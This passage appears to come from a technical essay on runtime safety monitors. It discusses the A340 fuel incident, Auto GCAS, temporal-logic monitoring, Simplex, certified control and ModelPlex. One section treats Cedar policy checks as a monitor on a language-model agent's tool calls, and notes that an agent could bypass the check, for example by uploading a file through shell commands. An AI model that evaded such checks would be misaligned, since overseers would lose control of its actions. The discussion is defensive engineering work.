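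A simple, separate backup unit sent a signal when the first engine's tank fell to between 704 and 840 kilograms of fuel, depending on the fuel's density and temperature. But the aircraft's warning computers ignored this signal unless both fuel computers had failed. One fuel computer was still reporting quantities, so the warning computers classed it as working and gave the pilots no low-fuel warning.

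A low fuel level was a good sign that an engine was about to run dry, but the failure of both computers was a poor sign that the main warning had been lost, because a computer can keep running after that warning has stopped working. Littlewood and Rushby found no explanation for this second condition in the report, but suggest that Airbus wanted to avoid false alarms. A working fuel computer has more sensor data than the backup and can judge the fuel level more accurately.

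If so, the designers guarded against the less serious error. A false low-fuel warning would have sent the pilots to a checklist, while a missed warning could stop an engine. The tank was losing about 2,000 kilograms an hour, so the backup signal would have reached the pilots 20 to 25 minutes before the engine lost power. Barnett concluded that they would then have moved the fuel by hand.

In addition to the poor fidelity, a programming error had stopped each fuel computer's internal checker from shutting the computer down when the computer failed to send a low-fuel warning.

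Barnett recommended that the backup signal trigger a warning whatever the state of the other systems. Airbus developed new wiring and software to do this. European rules already required an independent low-fuel warning on smaller aeroplanes and helicopters, but not on large airliners, and EASA agreed to work on a change.

Littlewood and Rushby would have checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. They consider a low level in the engine tanks a poor sign of a fuel system malfunction because it appears late. On Barnett's timeline, a distribution check could have raised the alarm within about ten minutes of the failure. By then the first engine's tank had fallen below the level at which it should have been refilled, while the centre tank held more than five tonnes of fuel.

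However, the fuel computers already had such a check. It should have produced a warning at that moment, but the warning depended on the connections that had failed. The aircraft needed a distribution check that was independent of the fuel computers.

The pilots had a similar difficulty. They opened the fuel page six times during those hours, for about 12 seconds at most. The total was what they expected because the aircraft hadn't lost any fuel, and no procedure required them to check which tanks it was in.

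### Auto GCAS: a condition that fits the danger

Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, so a ground-collision monitor that acted on height alone would interrupt them constantly. Auto GCAS instead predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery manoeuvre began now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. It takes control only when the path would pass too close to the ground. By then, an alert pilot would normally have pulled up.

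The design priorities, in order, are to do no harm, not to impede the pilot, and to avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because pilots would be tempted to switch off a system that kept interfering with their flying, and it couldn't protect them while it was off. The system prevents nuisance interventions mainly by acting at the last moment. The pilot can also override it, as Defence Blog reports, and can take back control once the aircraft is safe, according to Fliegerweb's *Auto-GCAS für F-35*.

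The system checks the aircraft's path, so it can save a pilot who is unconscious or one who is awake but looking the wrong way, without working out which is the problem. A monitor that tried to detect unconsciousness would need another stand-in, such as a lack of movement on the controls, and might miss the pilot who was awake. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes a video of one recovery, which was considered the system's fourth confirmed save.

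The highest official count comes from an undated US Air Force Research Laboratory page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, which credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The page also says that three-quarters of F-16 fatalities come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. The count of saves is good evidence that the condition detects real danger in time, but measuring how often the system pulls up unnecessarily would take a separate record of nuisance interventions.

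A well-chosen condition doesn't remove shared causes of failure either. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), written after a crash in Taiwan, a former F-16 instructor points out that Auto GCAS relies on data from the aircraft's mission computer and can't act if that computer has failed. This belongs in M<sub>1</sub> in the risk formula.

### Is a better condition worth the extra complexity?

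Writing better conditions, the obvious response to both airliner incidents, usually requires more inputs and more logic. Auto GCAS, for example, needs a terrain map, an accurate position and a model of how the aircraft climbs, all of which become part of the trusted part of the system. Making a condition more accurate may therefore make the monitor harder to verify.

A rough calculation shows when a more elaborate condition is worthwhile. Let u be the share of dangerous failures that the condition doesn't cover, and p the probability that the monitor is imperfect. If an imperfect monitor misses every failure, the expected share of missed failures is at most u + p. For a simple monitor with u = 1% and p = 0.1%, that total is 1.1%. If a more elaborate condition reduces u to 0.1% but raises p to 1%, the total is still 1.1%. If p rises only to 0.2%, the total falls to 0.3%. More thorough proof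 reduces only p, so designers should work on whichever is larger, u or p.

u is much harder to estimate than p. Engineers can reduce p with proofs and exhaustive tests, but they can learn u only from what happens in the world, and there are few records of rare dangers. Airbus told the NTSB that Flight 903 was the first reported case of such a reset during an upset, so engineers had little warning of the problem from earlier service.

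More elaborate conditions also give designers more chances to misjudge what is normal. On the A340, the correct fuel distribution changes throughout the flight, as the system refills tanks at different levels and moves fuel to and from the tail for balance, and Barnett doubted that pilots could form a confident idea of what was normal. Littlewood and Rushby think a check on the distribution would seldom raise false alarms, but the monitor would need rules for each phase of the flight. This would make it more complex than it first sounds, though still much simpler than the fuel computers.

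Some monitors can check a condition closer to the real danger with little extra logic. Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking conditions from the *safety case*, the structured argument that the whole system is safe, instead of from the component's requirements. Critical software usually meets its requirements, and the mistakes are often in the requirements themselves, so a monitor that checks the same requirements will miss those mistakes. For the A340, "every engine's tank has enough fuel" is closer to the danger than "open this valve when the tank falls to 17,200 kilograms", and no harder to check.

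A designer can also keep the condition and change the response. Flight 903's displays might have kept showing the readings during the self-test, with a caution beside them. Pilots would then sometimes see a false reading marked as doubtful, but a false alarm would no longer blank the displays during a stall.

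## What a monitor can check, and what each added capability costs

A designer who has found a condition close to the real danger still needs a monitor that can check it. To check some conditions, a monitor needs a record of the flight so far, a clock, or a model of how the drone moves. There are other conditions that no monitor can enforce. *Expressiveness* is the range of conditions that a monitor, or the language engineers write it in, can state and check. *Permissiveness* is the share of safe behaviour that a monitor allows.

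A monitor can be very expressive but not very permissive, or the reverse. One that never intervenes is perfectly permissive but checks nothing. One that can calculate a drone's stopping distance in any wind will still interrupt safe flights if its designer gives it a crude rule. But the two properties are linked, because a designer whose language can't state the exact boundary between safe and dangerous behavior has to use a stricter one.

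Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), explains why this substitute is acceptable for safety purposes. Enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the original, since forbidding more behaviour never breaks it. He adds that the stricter rule may forbid harmless behaviour and, in the extreme case, all behaviour. For example, a monitor that never lets the drone leave its depot fully enforces the geofence.

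### Conditions that a monitor can enforce

Schneider studied monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has access only to what has happened so far in one run, so whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. Every violation must also show after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later may repair it. Rules that meet these requirements are *safety properties*. Formally, a set P of acceptable runs is a safety property when every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.

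"The drone never leaves its permitted area" is a safety property, because a single position outside the area proves a violation. "The drone eventually delivers the parcel" isn't, because a drone that has flown for three hours without delivering the parcel might still deliver it. "The route never depends on who ordered the parcel" isn't one either, because a monitor would have to compare this flight with the one the drone would have made for a different customer.

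A monitor can enforce only safety properties, but it can't enforce all of them. "Deliver within 30 minutes" is a safety property because a violation is detectable as soon as the 30 minutes are up. Schneider pointed out that a monitor can't enforce such a deadline by stopping the program, because it can't stop the clock. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) makes this precise by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. In the paper's example, a monitor can enforce a ban on logging in for three time units after a failure, because it can block the login. It can't enforce delivery within three time units of a request, because the rule is broken by a tick, which the monitor can't prevent.

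A drone flying at full speed towards a fence one metre away has too much momentum for a monitor to prevent the crossing, just as a monitor cannot prevent a clock tick. Safeguard therefore uses inner boundaries so that it can act before a crossing becomes unavoidable.

A monitor with a fallback can enforce some requirements that Schneider's monitors could not. Suppose the drone must land within 30 seconds whenever an emergency helicopter enters the airspace. If the fallback can always land the drone in 20 seconds, the monitor can enforce this deadline by calling the fallback after 10 seconds.

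Engineers can't always automatically determine whether a rule is enforceable. Basin and colleagues show that a program can decide this for any rule that a finite state machine can recognise. However, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so the known methods may take exponentially long. For context-free rules, which can describe brackets nested to any depth, no program can decide it in every case.

### When a monitor can reach a verdict

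*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart) gives monitors three possible verdicts. A monitor reports *true* if every continuation of the run satisfies the condition, *false* if none does, and *inconclusive* otherwise. For the condition "no take-off until the self-test has passed", an early take-off gives *false*, a passed self-test gives *true*, and the verdict is *inconclusive* until one of them happens.

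A condition is *monitorable* after a given history if some continuation would let the monitor reach a verdict of true or false. "The drone will always get another satellite fix eventually" is never monitorable. After any finite flight, the fixes might continue forever or stop for good, so the monitor would always report "inconclusive".

Bauer and colleagues show that monitorable conditions include more than safety properties. For example, "the drone never leaves its area and eventually delivers the parcel" counts as monitorable because a monitor can report false when the drone leaves. But that monitor will never trigger the fallback for a drone that stays in its area without ever delivering the parcel. Roşu's *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* (2012) uses a narrower definition, under which a monitor must be able to detect every violation, and proves that the monitorable conditions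 are then exactly the safety properties. The narrower definition is the useful one for a monitor that has to trigger a fallback. A designer who reads that a tool accepts all "monitorable" conditions should check which definition is meant.

### Thresholds and state machines

The simplest useful monitor compares one reading with a fixed limit, such as a height of 120 metres. It stores only the limit and makes one comparison per reading. Engineers can test it exhaustively almost immediately, but it can't check the order of events or how long something lasts.

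A *state machine* can check the order of events. It stores which of a fixed number of states the system is in and updates that state as events occur. In Schneider's standard example, the machine stops a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The machine starts in a "no file read" state, where sending is allowed, and moves to a "file read" state, where it isn't. On the drone, a similar machine could forbid starting a new delivery after a low-battery warning. This machine needs one bit of memory and one table lookup per event, and a tester can try every event in both states.

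Schneider recommends writing a large policy as a collection of small machines, each of which can stop the program. Ten machines with four states each give a reviewer 40 states to examine, while a single merged machine could have 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million. As with the separate height and polygon checks, this reduction depends on the machines being unable to interfere with each other.

### Conditions about the past and the future

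State machines become hard to read as they grow, so engineers often write conditions in a temporal logic, a notation with operators for time. *Past-time* temporal logic has operators such as "once" and "since". It can state, for example, that the drone may take off only if the self-test has passed and no fault has occurred since. To check the "since" part, a monitor stores one bit, s, and updates it at each step:

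s = (test passes now) or (s was true at the last step, and there is no fault now).

A condition with five such operators needs about five bits of memory, whether the flight lasts a minute or ten hours. The monitor updates these bits in a fixed order, so its running time also has a fixed limit. If the monitor has eight yes-or-no inputs, testers can cover every combination of memory and input with 2<sup>5+8</sup> = 8,192 cases.

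This logic can't state anything that a state machine couldn't check, but a reviewer can read five operators more easily than a diagram with 32 states. It also suits safety monitoring, because Roşu proves that every safety property has the form "at every moment, the history so far is acceptable". No single notation can express every safety property, though, because there are as many safety properties as real numbers, and any notation has only as many formulas as there are whole numbers.

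Requirements often refer to future events instead, as in "after another aircraft appears, don't climb until it has gone". Linear temporal logic (LTL) has operators for this, but a monitor built from an LTL formula can be much larger than the formula. In Bauer and colleagues' method, a program first translates the formula into an automaton that may be in several states at once, because it follows several possible futures. The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. The program then converts it into an ordinary state machine with one current state, which can cause a second exponential increase in size.

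A formula of length n may therefore need on the order of 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup> states, and for some formulas no method can avoid this kind of growth. The value of 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup> is 256 when n is 3 and about 4.3 billion when n is 5. A monitor with 4.3 billion states could record its current state in only 32 bits, but a table of what to do in each state would be far too large to review.

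Typical requirements produce much smaller monitors. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for a widely used collection of software specifications, and almost all of them had fewer than 100 states and transitions. When the finished monitor would be too large, its designers can skip the second conversion and have the monitor track a set of possible states while it runs. This saves memory but takes more computation at each step.

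For approval, the actual size of the generated state machine matters more than its worst-case size. Engineers can review a hundred states and transitions by hand, and that review also checks the tool that produced them.

### Deadlines and time windows

A monitor can enforce a requirement that something eventually happens, or at least detect a violation, once the requirement has a time limit. *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, by Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, describes R2U2, a monitoring framework first designed for an experimental electric aircraft at NASA. One of its rules required the aircraft to reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a take-off command. At ten readings a second, a monitor can check this with a single countdown from 400, which fits in nine bits. One countdown is enough even if several commands arrive, because the oldest unanswered command always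 reaches its deadline first.

Other timed conditions need much more memory. One example is "if the drone was above 100 metres exactly 30 seconds ago, it must be below 50 metres now". At ten readings a second, the monitor has to store 300 yes-or-no answers, each recording whether the drone was above 100 metres at one reading. The memory then has 2<sup>300</sup> possible contents, too many to test exhaustively, so engineers must instead prove that the storage works as a queue. Doubling the rate of readings doubles the memory. The clock also becomes a trusted part of the system, since a slow clock would delay every alarm.

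Handwritten monitors tend to get timing wrong, as Schirmer and colleagues unintentionally show. In their example, the altimeter must show the aircraft rising over three readings within a second of a command to climb. The rule takes four statements in RTLola, a monitoring language from the CISPA research centre in Germany. Their handwritten version takes 41 lines of pseudo-code and needs a separate process to run the timer. It also overwrites its result at every reading and checks the result only when the second is up, so an aircraft that climbed promptly and then levelled off would set off a false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues don't mention this flaw, and a reader could easily miss it.

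### Arithmetic over streams of data

RTLola treats each quantity as a stream of values and lets engineers define new streams with equations. It can therefore check calculated quantities, such as whether the average altitude over one second differs from the previous second's average by no more than five metres.

How much memory the monitor needs depends on the statistic it computes. For an average, it can keep a running total and a count. For a median, it has to store every reading in the window, so its memory use is unbounded unless there is a limit on how many readings can arrive per second. Schirmer and colleagues recommend computing such statistics from log files after the flight.

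A monitor's memory use can also grow with the number of things a rule applies to. If the drone must reach each new waypoint within that waypoint's own time limit, the monitor needs a timer for every waypoint, and nobody knows in advance how many there will be. RTLola can express this rule but can't guarantee a memory limit for it. An operator could avoid the problem by accepting at most, say, 50 waypoints. That limit would barely restrict a delivery drone, and engineers would have a monitor of fixed size to verify.

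A cap on memory doesn't help if the monitor has to give its verdict as early as possible. It must then determine whether any future could still satisfy the condition, which can be impossible when the condition involves arithmetic. *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (2022) extends LTL with linear arithmetic on values within and across steps. Monitoring these conditions is undecidable in general, so no program can give the right verdict in every case, but it is decidable for certain classes of conditions. For example, a condition can require each number to follow from the last by the Collatz rule (halve it if even, triple it and add one if odd) and the sequence to reach 1 eventually. To report "false" as early as possible, a monitor would have to determine which starting numbers never reach 1.

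Roşu proves, more generally, that for any set of whole numbers, however hard it is to tell which numbers belong to it, there is a safety property whose monitor would have to solve that problem. A safety property can therefore be impractical to check.

Designers can avoid the problem by having the monitor calculate only from values it has already received. *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, by Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues, describes how RTLola's tools can then check before a flight that the equations have exactly one solution, calculate how many past values each stream needs, and find an order of evaluation in which no equation uses a value before it is ready. The compiler then produces code with comments that link each part to a line of the specification, which helps with the record-keeping that DO-178C requires.

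One published example is a monitor for air taxis that compares other aircraft's reported positions with readings from a second sensor. One requirement is that the bearing error must not exceed 0.8 degrees beyond 14 nautical miles. In the specification, the stream for this requirement is true when the error exceeds the limit, but the alarm sounds when the stream is false. The monitor would therefore sound the alarm when the error is within the limit and stay silent when it is too large.

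Even a perfect translation of this specification would preserve the mistake. The excerpt of generated code contains a different mistake. It applies the arctangent to the wrong part of a formula, although the comment above it gives the formula correctly. Both mistakes are in an illustration, not in a flying system. They suggest that a readable language makes mistakes easier to find when someone checks for them.

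### Predicting where the drone can go

The monitors so far check what has already happened, which may be too late for a machine with momentum. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, combine a state machine with a simulation of the near future. Their fallback has a region within which it can keep the system safe indefinitely. At each time step, the monitor works as follows:

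1. It asks the complex component for its next commands, up to a fixed number N of steps ahead.
2. It simulates those commands and runs the state machine on the simulated events.
3. If the simulation reaches the fallback's region without breaking the rule, the monitor allows the first command and stores the rest.
4. If it doesn't, the system carries out the commands stored at an earlier step, which lead back to the region, and the fallback takes over.

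The drone may therefore leave the fallback's region as long as the monitor has already checked a way back. This makes the monitor more permissive than one that switches at the region's edge. The monitor can also enforce rules about order, such as visiting one waypoint before another, which a simple boundary can't express.

The monitor may have to simulate N + 1 steps for each real one. With N at 50 and ten real steps a second, that is 510 simulated steps a second. A modern processor can do this easily, but each batch of 51 has to finish on time. The larger drawback is that the model of the drone's motion must now be trusted too. If the model leaves out the wind, the way back may work only in the simulation. Abate and colleagues extend their design to disturbances of limited size, but the monitor then has to allow for every path those disturbances could produce.

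Exhaustive testing is no longer possible at this level, because position and velocity in three dimensions, at 16 bits per component, already make 2<sup>96</sup> cases. Engineers instead have to prove that the predicted positions always include the real one if the model is right, and use flight tests to check the model.

### What a simple margin costs

The delivery drone doesn't need a full simulation to show what extra expressiveness can buy. Suppose its permitted area is a square 400 metres across, it never flies faster than 20 metres per second, and its fallback brakes at 4 metres per second squared. From a speed v, with braking a, it needs a distance of

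d = v<sup>2</sup> / 2a

to stop. At full speed this is 50 metres. The simplest monitor ignores the drone's speed and calls the fallback whenever the drone comes within 50 metres of the fence. This leaves an inner square 300 metres across, which is only 56% of the area.

A slightly more expressive monitor calculates the margin from the current speed.

| Speed | Margin needed | Usable area with that margin | Usable area with the fixed margin |
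|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 3.1 m | 97% | 56% |
| 10 m/s | 12.5 m | 88% | 56% |
| 15 m/s | 28.1 m | 74% | 56% |
| 20 m/s | 50 m | 56% | 56% |

If the drone always flew at 5 metres per second and spread its time evenly over the square, the fixed monitor's permissiveness would be about 58%, meaning that its margin would leave the drone undisturbed in about 58% of its safe positions. A customer who lived 20 metres from the edge could never receive a parcel, even though the drone could approach slowly and stop with plenty of room.

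The monitor can compare v<sup>2</sup> with 2ad using only a few extra multiplications and no memory. But with 16 bits each for speed and distance, the exhaustive test takes 72 minutes instead of a fraction of a second.

The speed-dependent monitor now relies on a speed reading. If that reading sticks at 5 metres per second while the drone flies at 20, the fallback will start braking 3 metres from the fence and the drone will stop 47 metres beyond it. The fixed-margin monitor doesn't use the speed reading, although something else has to guarantee the speed limit. Both monitors rely on the braking figure, but the extra space in the fixed margin also protects against mistakes in the safety argument, such as overestimating the braking. If a tailwind reduces braking to 3 metres per second squared, a drone at 5 metres per second needs 4.2 metres to stop. It would overshoot the fence by about a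 metre with the speed-dependent monitor and stop 46 metres short of it with the fixed one.

A designer can buy back much of that protection cheaply. Suppose the true speed may be 1 metre per second above the reading, braking may be as weak as 3 metres per second squared, and the monitor may react a tenth of a second late. At a reading of 5 metres per second, the margin becomes

6<sup>2</sup> / (2 × 3) + 0.1 × 6 = 6.6 metres,

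which still leaves 94% of the square usable. With the same braking and delay, the fixed margin grows to almost 69 metres and leaves 43%. Here the more expressive monitor is clearly worth having, as long as the drone has a speed sensor that engineers can trust to within 1 metre per second.

A proof can also reveal missing assumptions. Slagel and colleagues verified a braking monitor that keeps one drone from getting too close to another. During the proof, they found they had to add an upper limit on the time between checks.

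A milder response can also make a monitor more permissive, as it might have on Flight 903. In Torens and colleagues' design, the air taxi's avoidance system can keep running when the monitor can't validate all of the system's data. If another aircraft isn't reporting its altitude, for example, the monitor can restrict the system to horizontal manoeuvres.

### Measured gains

The drone calculation uses invented numbers, but Bak, Johnson and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2014). They extended the usual Simplex monitor, which uses a precomputed switching region. Their monitor also calculates, at run time, which states the machine could reach if the complex controller kept control a little longer and the simple one then took over. If all of those states are safe and lead back into the region, the complex controller can stay in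 control.

On an inverted pendulum, a standard laboratory problem in which a cart moves to keep a pole upright, the usable region was 227% larger than with the earlier method. The calculation has to finish within the controller's time step, so it quickly produces a safe but cautious answer, then refines it for as long as time allows. The larger region is strong evidence that a fixed region can rule out much safe behaviour. However, the pendulum has only a few variables, and such calculations generally become harder as variables are added.

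Work on aircraft has mostly examined whether a monitor written in a special language can run reliably beside the system it checks. Torens and colleagues report that earlier projects successfully tested RTLola monitors on unmanned aircraft. Copilot, a similar language developed with NASA's support, generates C programs that use a fixed amount of memory and time, so it excludes conditions that need unlimited storage. Pike and colleagues' *Copilot: Monitoring Embedded Systems* describes two avionics case studies, one with redundant airspeed sensors. These projects show that monitors that check conditions much more complex than a threshold are practical in flight, but they provide less evidence about how many unnecessary interventions a more complex condition prevents.

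### Cedar and the rules for software agents

Designers of software that controls access to data also have to trade expressiveness against ease of checking. Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon for writing authorisation policies, which state who may do what to which resource. A policy permits or forbids a kind of request, and may add conditions, such as that a refund must be below £100. Cedar refuses a request if no policy permits it, or if any policy forbids it, even when others permit it.

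The policy language's designers left out loops and any way for a policy to store information between requests. Every check therefore finishes, and its result depends only on the request, the policies and the data supplied with them. The restrictions also allow policies to be translated into logical formulas that a solver can analyse. Before changing its policies, a company can use the solver to check, across every possible request, whether the new set would permit any that the old set refused.

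Amazon now also uses Cedar to control software agents, programs in which a language model decides what to do next. An agent acts through *tool calls*, such as a request to send an email or issue a refund. In Amazon's AgentCore service, a gateway intercepts each call and checks it against the Cedar policies before the tool runs. The language model is the complex component, the policy check is the monitor, and refusing the call is the fallback.

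A refund limit is easy to write in Cedar, but Schneider's rule against sending a message after reading a file is harder, because it needs one bit of memory and a Cedar policy has none. The surrounding software can record that the agent has opened a confidential file and include that fact with each later request, so that a policy can forbid sending. That software must then be trusted too, and analyzing the policies alone won't show whether it sets the bit correctly.

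Someone also has to decide which tools count as sending. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the rule works only if its author has found them all. An agent that can run shell commands may be able to upload the file without calling the email tool.

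## Checking more while trusting little

Most of the richer conditions in the previous section gave engineers a larger monitor to verify. Sometimes they can avoid this by moving the hard part of the check outside the trusted part. The complex component can do the work and supply evidence, a tool can do it while generating the monitor, or engineers can do it on ordinary computers before the machine runs.

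### Checking an answer instead of finding it

Sha illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have formally verified BubbleSort, a short program that repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, but can't verify a faster, more complicated program. They can still use the fast program if a checker examines its output. To confirm that n items are in order, the checker compares each item with the next, which takes n − 1 comparisons. BubbleSort may need n(n − 1)/2. For a million items, the checker makes about a million comparisons, while BubbleSort may make about 500 billion.

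The checker must confirm both that the output is in order and that it contains exactly the original items. Without the second check, a faulty program could pass by returning an empty list or a million copies of the number 7. Sha's design guarantees that the output is a rearrangement of the original list, whatever the fast program does. The program can move items only through a small verified object called "permute", which has no operation for changing, adding or deleting them.

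The program might also never finish, so the system sets a timer. If time runs out or the order is wrong, BubbleSort sorts the list. The final answer is correct no matter what does the fast sorting, which Sha notes could even be a person. Engineers have to trust BubbleSort, the permute object with its order check, the timer, and the separation that stops the fast program from corrupting them.

A correct fallback can still be too slow. For example, a system may need a list of a million items sorted within a minute, but BubbleSort could take 83 minutes at 100 million comparisons a second.

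Control is harder to check than sorting, because there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's Simplex monitors therefore check only whether the simple controller could still recover after the command.

An earlier use of the idea is proof-carrying code, which George Necula described in 1997. Whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it obeys the recipient's safety rules. Finding the proof may be difficult, but the recipient's computer only has to check its steps. In a monitored system, a *certificate* is evidence supplied with a proposed action that lets a small checker confirm the action is safe. (It has nothing to do with the type certificate that an authority issues for an airliner.)

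### A car that must show the road is clear

*Certified Control*, by Daniel Jackson and colleagues at MIT and elsewhere, applies certificates to self-driving cars. Its main example is driving in snow with LiDAR, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses. A monitor that read the scanner directly would have to tell snowflakes from obstacles. A motorcycle may block fewer than a tenth of the readings, and heavy snow could reflect more than that. A monitor that only counted nearby reflections would therefore either miss the motorcycle or brake for the snow. A proper snow filter would probably make the monitor too complicated to verify.

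Jackson's team leaves the filtering to the car's main controller, which must then give the monitor a certificate with up to three parts:

- the proposed action, such as carrying on at the current speed
- sensor readings that support the action, with the sensor's digital signature so that the controller can't alter or invent them
- where necessary, an interpretation of the readings, such as a claimed distance to the nearest obstacle.

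The controller chooses which readings to include, so it could leave out the ones that show an obstacle. But each reading is evidence that the laser hit nothing before the point where it reflected. If the controller leaves out the readings from a fallen branch, no evidence shows that the space where the branch lies is clear.

The monitor looks for such holes with three checks. Every reading must lie beyond the car's stopping distance. The readings must span the lane from edge to edge and from top to bottom. Neighbouring readings in a row must not be too far apart, and neither must neighbouring rows.

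This is enough because, in a single row that spans the lane with no gap wider than δ, any object wider than δ must cover at least one reading's position. If the object stood within the stopping distance, it would block the laser, and that reading would fail the distance check. The team proved this by hand and used Z3, a program that searches for counterexamples, to confirm it for every row length from 3 to 99 readings.

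The argument for height is similar, but the paper's bound appears to be slightly too small. The readings in a row may lie above or below the row's stated height by up to a permitted deviation. The paper adds this deviation to the spacing between rows once, but it should add it twice, because the upper row's readings may all be too high while the lower row's are too low. With rows 20 centimetres apart and a permitted deviation of 2, the paper claims that no wide object taller than 22 centimetres can escape detection, but a 23-centimetre box could. The bound is easy to fix, but the Z3 check didn't reveal the mistake because it covered only the one-dimensional case, and a perfect proof of the monitor's code wouldn't have revealed it either.

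The monitor must also get its limits from somewhere other than the controller. In the published design, the certificate includes the stopping distance, the lane edges and the largest permitted gaps, and the monitor's code uses whatever values it receives. If a faulty controller sent a permitted gap of ten metres, the monitor could approve driving into a parked car. In a real vehicle, the monitor would have to store these values itself or check them against a trusted source.

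### What the car experiments found

The team tested the design on a tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow. The monitor accepted certificates when the road beyond the confetti was clear. They then altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered out plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. The monitor rejected the resulting certificates, which had gaps where the cables were.

For one setting, an earlier version of *Certified Control* reports that the monitor could rule out obstacles at least 3.5 centimetres wide at 3.7 metres, but only those at least 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 miles per hour. At that distance, it would detect a car but could miss a motorcycle. The certificate was about 3 kilobytes, and the monitor checked it in tens of milliseconds. Requiring more readings would reveal narrower objects but make the certificate larger and slower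 to check.

The final monitor has 32 lines of code, while the controller uses 2,162 to filter the snow and build the certificate. Only 98 of those are specific to the certificate and the rest belong to two general-purpose libraries, but engineers who wanted to trust the controller would have to verify the libraries too. The earlier monitor had 82 lines. Much of the reduction probably came from making the controller sort the readings and state each row's height, so that the monitor only had to check them. This change also removed Python's sorting function from the trusted code.

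A hand proof of the 32 lines was then nearly trivial. For comparison, *Certified Control* cites seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, which took 25 to 30 person-years and about 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate, the monitor would take about a month and the controller about six years. However, the experiments used the earlier code, so the proof doesn't cover everything that ran on the car. The team also hadn't yet implemented signatures for the LiDAR readings, but in timing tests a simple scheme signed and verified 100 readings in 1.4 milliseconds, so signatures shouldn't slow the monitor much.

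The team also built a certificate for lane markings, but had not verified the monitor that checks it. The controller supplies a camera image and two curves for the lane lines, and the monitor checks that the curves are parallel, the right distance apart and aligned with visible markings. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driving system, the monitor caught several wrong lane lines, all of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. It also failed to confirm lanes when the paint had faded or queuing cars hid the lines. Each check took about 0.18 seconds, during which a car at 70 miles per hour travels 5.6 metres. These tests show that the method can work, but the paper doesn't give the rates of missed detections and false alarms needed to judge its reliability.

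In another test, the team raised one lane line on a platform to imitate a bright reflection on a concrete barrier. From the camera's position, the lines looked normal. A certificate that added LiDAR readings showed that one line wasn't on the ground, and the monitor rejected it. But the controller supplied the ground's position to the monitor without evidence, so the complicated algorithm that finds the ground had to stay in the trusted part.

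Certificates add a source of false alarms, since a bug in the controller can produce a bad certificate for a safe action. Some answers also have no evidence that is easy to check. If the delivery drone's network proposes a route, a monitor can test each leg against a list of obstacles, but evidence that *no* safe route exists might have to cover every possible route. A monitor rarely needs such evidence, because it can refuse any action without a valid certificate.

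### Proving the monitor correct

If the component can't supply evidence, the monitor must itself determine whether an action is safe. Engineers can then write a short specification and have a tool generate the monitor along with a proof. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) start with a mathematical model of what the controller may do and how the machine responds, and prove that the model stays safe however long it runs. Their tool then derives an arithmetic condition from the model and proves that the safety result applies to the real machine whenever the condition holds.

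Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, use the example of a robot driving towards an obstacle at distance d. Its top speed is V, and the controller runs at least once every ε seconds. The robot can travel at most εV before the next check, so the generated monitor allows a new speed v only if

(d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v ≤ V) or v = 0.

It also makes some bookkeeping checks, such as whether the controller has changed the distance reading. With a top speed of 25 centimetres per second and a delay of 0.22 seconds, the robot may keep driving only if it is at least 5.5 centimetres from the obstacle.

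An engineer could have written that condition without help. A car that accelerates needs a longer one. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, give an example in which a disturbance of up to D can add to the car's acceleration A or weaken its braking B. If the car is travelling at speed v and the next check is up to T seconds away, it may accelerate only if the gap to the obstacle is greater than

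Tv + (A + D)T<sup>2</sup>/2 + (v + (A + D)T)<sup>2</sup> / 2(B − D).

The first two terms are the distance the car may cover before the next check, and the last is its braking distance from the speed it may have reached by then. At 5 metres per second, with A = 2, B = 4, D = 1 and T = 0.1, the gap must be more than about 5.2 metres. It would be easy to leave out a term by mistake, but then the tool couldn't prove that the car always stops in time.

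ModelPlex generates a second monitor, which checks that the machine is moving as the model predicts. For the robot, this monitor compares successive distance readings with the top speed.

### How far down the proof goes

ModelPlex proves an arithmetic formula correct, but someone still has to turn the formula into a program, and programs round numbers. Dill and colleagues had the same problem with their polygon check, which they could only test. Bohrer and colleagues account for rounding by calculating with ranges. If a value's range is 5.4 to 5.6, the monitor can't confirm that the value is at least 5.5, so it calls the fallback. They then use CakeML, a compiler that has itself been proved correct, to extend the safety result to the machine code that the processor runs.

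They tested the result on a small robot that started 75 centimetres from an obstacle. One controller deliberately accelerated to full speed near the obstacle. The fallback took over when the robot was about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres away.

The tools that produce the proofs need checking too. Bohrer and colleagues applied the certificate idea to one of these design tools, the program that proves the model safe. The program can export its proof, and they built a verified checker for these proofs.

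| | What the developers proved | Where the proof ends | What engineers still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Control*, LiDAR monitor | The code makes the checks in its specification | Source code | Python, the scanner, the position of the lane |
| Mitsch and Platzer | If the condition holds, the model's safety result applies | Arithmetic formula | The program that evaluates the formula, the sensors |
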